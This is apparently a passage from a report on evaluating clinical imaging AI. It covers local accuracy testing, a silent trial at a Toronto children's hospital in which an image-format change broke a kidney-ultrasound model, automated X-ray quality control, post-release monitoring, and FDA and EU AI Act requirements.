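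The earlier cases fit into this order. The skin photographs illustrate the audit, and the pneumonia X-rays illustrate the hospital-only baseline and the external test. The COVID-19 coughs show why the internal test needs a matched set. The Alzheimer's recordings, fake voices and cancer slides illustrate the next three rows. Attribution maps, like those for the horse photographs, can suggest cues for an intervention test. When researchers can't easily edit a cue, as with age in chest X-rays, they can vary how strongly the networks encode it.

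The team should set the numerical limits before anyone sees the results, because after years of work people may be tempted to accept a disappointing score. The right limits depend on the use. A screening programme that sends every positive case to a specialist can tolerate more false alarms than a system that decides on treatment. If the developer retrains the model at any stage, the new version has to go through the tests again, because two networks with the same score on internal data can behave differently elsewhere.

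A hospital buying a commercial product usually can't audit the training data or retrain the model. But it can test the product on local data, sort its own patients into subgroups, and run the product on edited images, as researchers did with scale bars on skin photographs.

### Why a hospital should test on its own data

Products that do the same job can perform very differently in practice. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study by researchers in India, compared several eye-screening systems. Sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificity from 14.3% to 96.0%. The system with the highest overall accuracy (88.4%) had a sensitivity of 68.3%, so a programme that chose it for its accuracy might not have noticed that it missed almost a third of cases.

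Equipment and staff matter too. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports a test of a commercial algorithm developed with hospital photographs of dilated eyes. For the test, field workers photographed 11,199 people in India at home, using a handheld camera and without dilating their pupils. The algorithm identified only 62.7% of the eyes that needed referral, and fewer than a third of the eyes it flagged needed referral.

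A local test needs enough diseased patients to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a system catches 90 of 100 diseased patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. In Brant and colleagues' sample, 3.7% of the gradable images showed severe disease, so a clinic with similar patients would need about 2,700 gradable images to find 100 severe cases. A small clinic may have to pool its data with clinics that use the same cameras and procedures.

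The hospital can also use the local data to help choose the cut-off. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026), Xi and Golden describe how Google set a separate cut-off for each of five British breast-screening services, which differed in their patients and routines. The hospital should choose the cut-off on one part of its data and measure accuracy on another, or it will overestimate the accuracy.

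### A silent trial at a children's hospital

In a silent trial, a system runs on live data while the people making decisions cannot see its outputs. Researchers also call this a shadow trial or a silent evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*).

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed example from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Some infants have a swollen kidney because urine does not drain properly. Most get better without treatment, but some have an obstruction and need surgery. The hospital's researchers had trained a network to recognise infants with an obstruction from ultrasound images, hoping to spare the rest invasive tests. They set a cut-off meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys.

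From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate team ran the network on each new scan and recorded its predictions. The team later looked up which children the doctors had chosen to operate on. The team had to hide the predictions from the doctors because surgery was also the label. If a high score had led doctors to operate, the score itself would have helped to make the prediction correct.

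| Test images | Change to the system | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the original set | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Child's age and side of the kidney added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Images saved again as JPEGs | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial | Saved as JPEGs, and retrained with the first trial's images added | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

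The network flagged every kidney as obstructed on live scans because the file format had changed. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some fine detail that the new PNG images kept. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, AUC rose to 0.84. The researchers had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, against 61) and more often had the obstruction on the right, but giving the network this information barely helped.

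This was domain shift rather than a shortcut. If all the training images were JPEGs, the format could not have helped the network distinguish obstructed kidneys from others. A data audit would have shown no utility for the format, and a subgroup test would have had only one group. The problem appeared only when the network received files in the format the hospital now produced.

The researchers had used the first trial to find the fault, so the score of 0.84 was not an independent test of the repair. They therefore ran a second silent trial on 202 new patients, and the AUC was 0.92. This is good evidence that the repair worked, although the added training images may account for some of the gain.

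The system still raised many false alarms. The second trial had 75 images of obstructed kidneys and 636 of other kidneys. At 99% sensitivity and 52% specificity, the network would flag about 380 images, and only about one in five of those would show an obstruction. In the subgroups for sex, side and ultrasound machine, sensitivity was at least 96% and specificity ranged from 48% to 60%, but the 100% sensitivity for girls was based on only six images of obstructed kidneys.

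A silent trial can also show whether the system fits into a working day. Kwong and colleagues timed the software, which gave an answer in under a minute, and surveyed families about the use of AI in their care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) recommends testing difficult inputs at this stage, such as scans with severe metal artefacts, and completing an ethics review. It also recommends checking for bias across patient groups before anyone relies on the outputs.

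How long the trial must run depends on how soon staff can learn the correct answers. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at a London children's hospital of a model that predicted length of stay, which staff know as soon as the child goes home. In cancer screening, the correct answers take much longer to learn. Xi and Golden describe a silent run of Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, which lasted about two months at each of two services. The system typically took 17.7 minutes to produce a result, and the run showed that current images differed from the historical ones. The team adjusted the cut-offs according to how many women the system would have called back. This controls the workload but can't show how many cancers the system misses, which the researchers had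 tested earlier on stored mammograms with 39 months of follow-up.

### Rejecting unsuitable inputs

Many live systems check each input before the classifier grades it. The check can be a simple rule, such as rejecting a file with the wrong dimensions, or a second network that scores image quality. Inputs that fail go to a person, or staff retake the picture.

Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, built a set of such checks called AutoQC. They developed it on X-rays from the UK and Spain and tested it on three other collections. The data came from 39 centres in seven countries and totalled 21,862 images after they selected one per patient. The software has four stages, and each standardises the image for the next and marks unsuitable X-rays for review or exclusion. Among other things, it adjusts brightness, corrects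 rotation, crops the borders, removes printed text, and looks for side views and poor quality.

The software removed all the printed text from 88.5% of images, and another 8.9% had no text to remove. But in about one image in 200, it mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for text and painted over part of the lungs. A few such errors may do little harm in a training set, but in live use one could erase a sign of disease.

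The quality check caught only 34.0% of poor images and wrongly flagged 3.3% of good ones. It failed mostly on scratches and missing pixels. When the researchers left out images with those faults, it caught all the other poor images, which had problems such as blurring or low contrast. A quality filter therefore needs testing against each kind of fault a hospital expects, because it can miss one kind entirely without this being clear from the overall detection rate.

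Selby and colleagues also found that the information stored with an X-ray is a poor substitute for checking the image. The description field named the direction of the view in only 56.5% of files, and relying on it would have labelled a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of those. They designed AutoQC for cleaning datasets, so a hospital would have to test it for screening live images before using it that way. AutoQC took about 17 seconds per image on a powerful server.

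Removing text from X-rays can also remove a shortcut. When the researchers trained networks on the original images to recognise the direction of a frontal X-ray, the networks became less accurate on images with the text removed. Networks trained on images without text did well whether or not the test images contained it. But a quality filter will usually accept an image with a misleading cue, such as a chest drain, if the image is sharp and correctly exposed.

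A stricter filter rejects more readable images, while a looser one grades more images that it should reject. In India, Google's system rejected 20.9% of the sampled images, while specialists considered 13.1% ungradable. It therefore rejected at least 351 images that the specialists could read. It rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people, so older patients bore more of the extra referrals. The algorithm for handheld cameras made both kinds of error, rejecting about 9% of the readable images and grading about 35% of those it should have rejected.

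Developers should report the rejection rate alongside accuracy. Suppose a system catches 97% of diseased eyes among the images it accepts, but rejects 21% of images from diseased and healthy eyes alike. It then finds only about 77% of diseased eyes on its own. Whether disease is found in the rejected group depends on what happens to those patients next, which in Thailand meant a trip to another clinic.

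### Limited release and monitoring

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to a system's outputs, because nobody acts on them. In a second study that Xi and Golden describe, 22 mammogram readers settled disagreements between a human reader and the AI system on stored cases. In 93 cases of cancer, they overruled the system's correct recommendation to call the woman back. Most of these were cancers that are hard to see. People can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong answer because a computer gave it.

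In a limited release, staff use the outputs at a few sites under close supervision. The prospective study in Thailand followed this approach, with a specialist checking every image as a safeguard. Observers at the sites can notice things that accuracy figures don't measure, as Beede and colleagues did. If the system will affect treatment, a randomised trial can then show whether patients do better with it.

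After a wider release, cameras, patients and staff habits keep changing, and software updates can make a model worse. Specialists graded about 400 randomly chosen images a quarter from all the places using Google's system. The Indian study used 4,537 of these images from 45 sites over four and a half years. Specialists found severe disease in 146 of them, and the system had referred all of these patients for one reason or another. With so few cases, though, the true miss rate could still be around 2%.

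Samples of this size are too small to reveal a sudden failure quickly. At the rate in the Indian data, 400 images contain about 13 severe cases. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 85%, the expected number of cases graded too low in one quarter would rise from less than one to about two, which could easily be chance. A hospital can get an earlier warning by tracking the share of images the system rejects and the share of patients it refers, at each site and for each camera. Both figures are available every day and need no expert labels. A jump in either one does not prove that accuracy has fallen, but the team can then check the site or camera where it occurred.

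Little has yet been published on monitoring clinical AI in live use. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and included 18 in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Only some of these involved monitoring in live use, mostly in wealthy countries and often in radiology. They found that monitoring was more useful when a hospital had already decided who would act on a warning and how.

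### What regulators ask

In the United States, software that analyses medical images generally counts as a medical device. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions, but the exemption for such software still does not cover image analysis. The agency also withdrew a 2017 guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

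The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the document closest to the checks in the table. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) summarises it as advice on what manufacturers should submit for approval and how they should design, deploy and maintain their products. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says that the FDA wants developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor for drift after release.

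This guidance was still a draft in July 2026, when the FDA's page marked it "Not for implementation". Earlier that year, the final version was on the FDA's B-list, the lower of two priority levels. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The recommendations in a final version would still not bind manufacturers.

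Two related FDA documents are narrower in scope. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, covers plans that let a manufacturer agree changes to a model in advance. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI.

The European Union's AI Act will set binding requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 10, training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and account for the setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must state how accurate it is.

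The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act requires a specific test for shortcuts. A data audit could help a developer meet Article 10, and external and local tests could support a claim of accuracy under Article 15. But unless a regulator or buyer asks for the comparison, a developer could collect representative X-rays of collapsed lungs and report high average accuracy without ever comparing patients with and without a chest drain.
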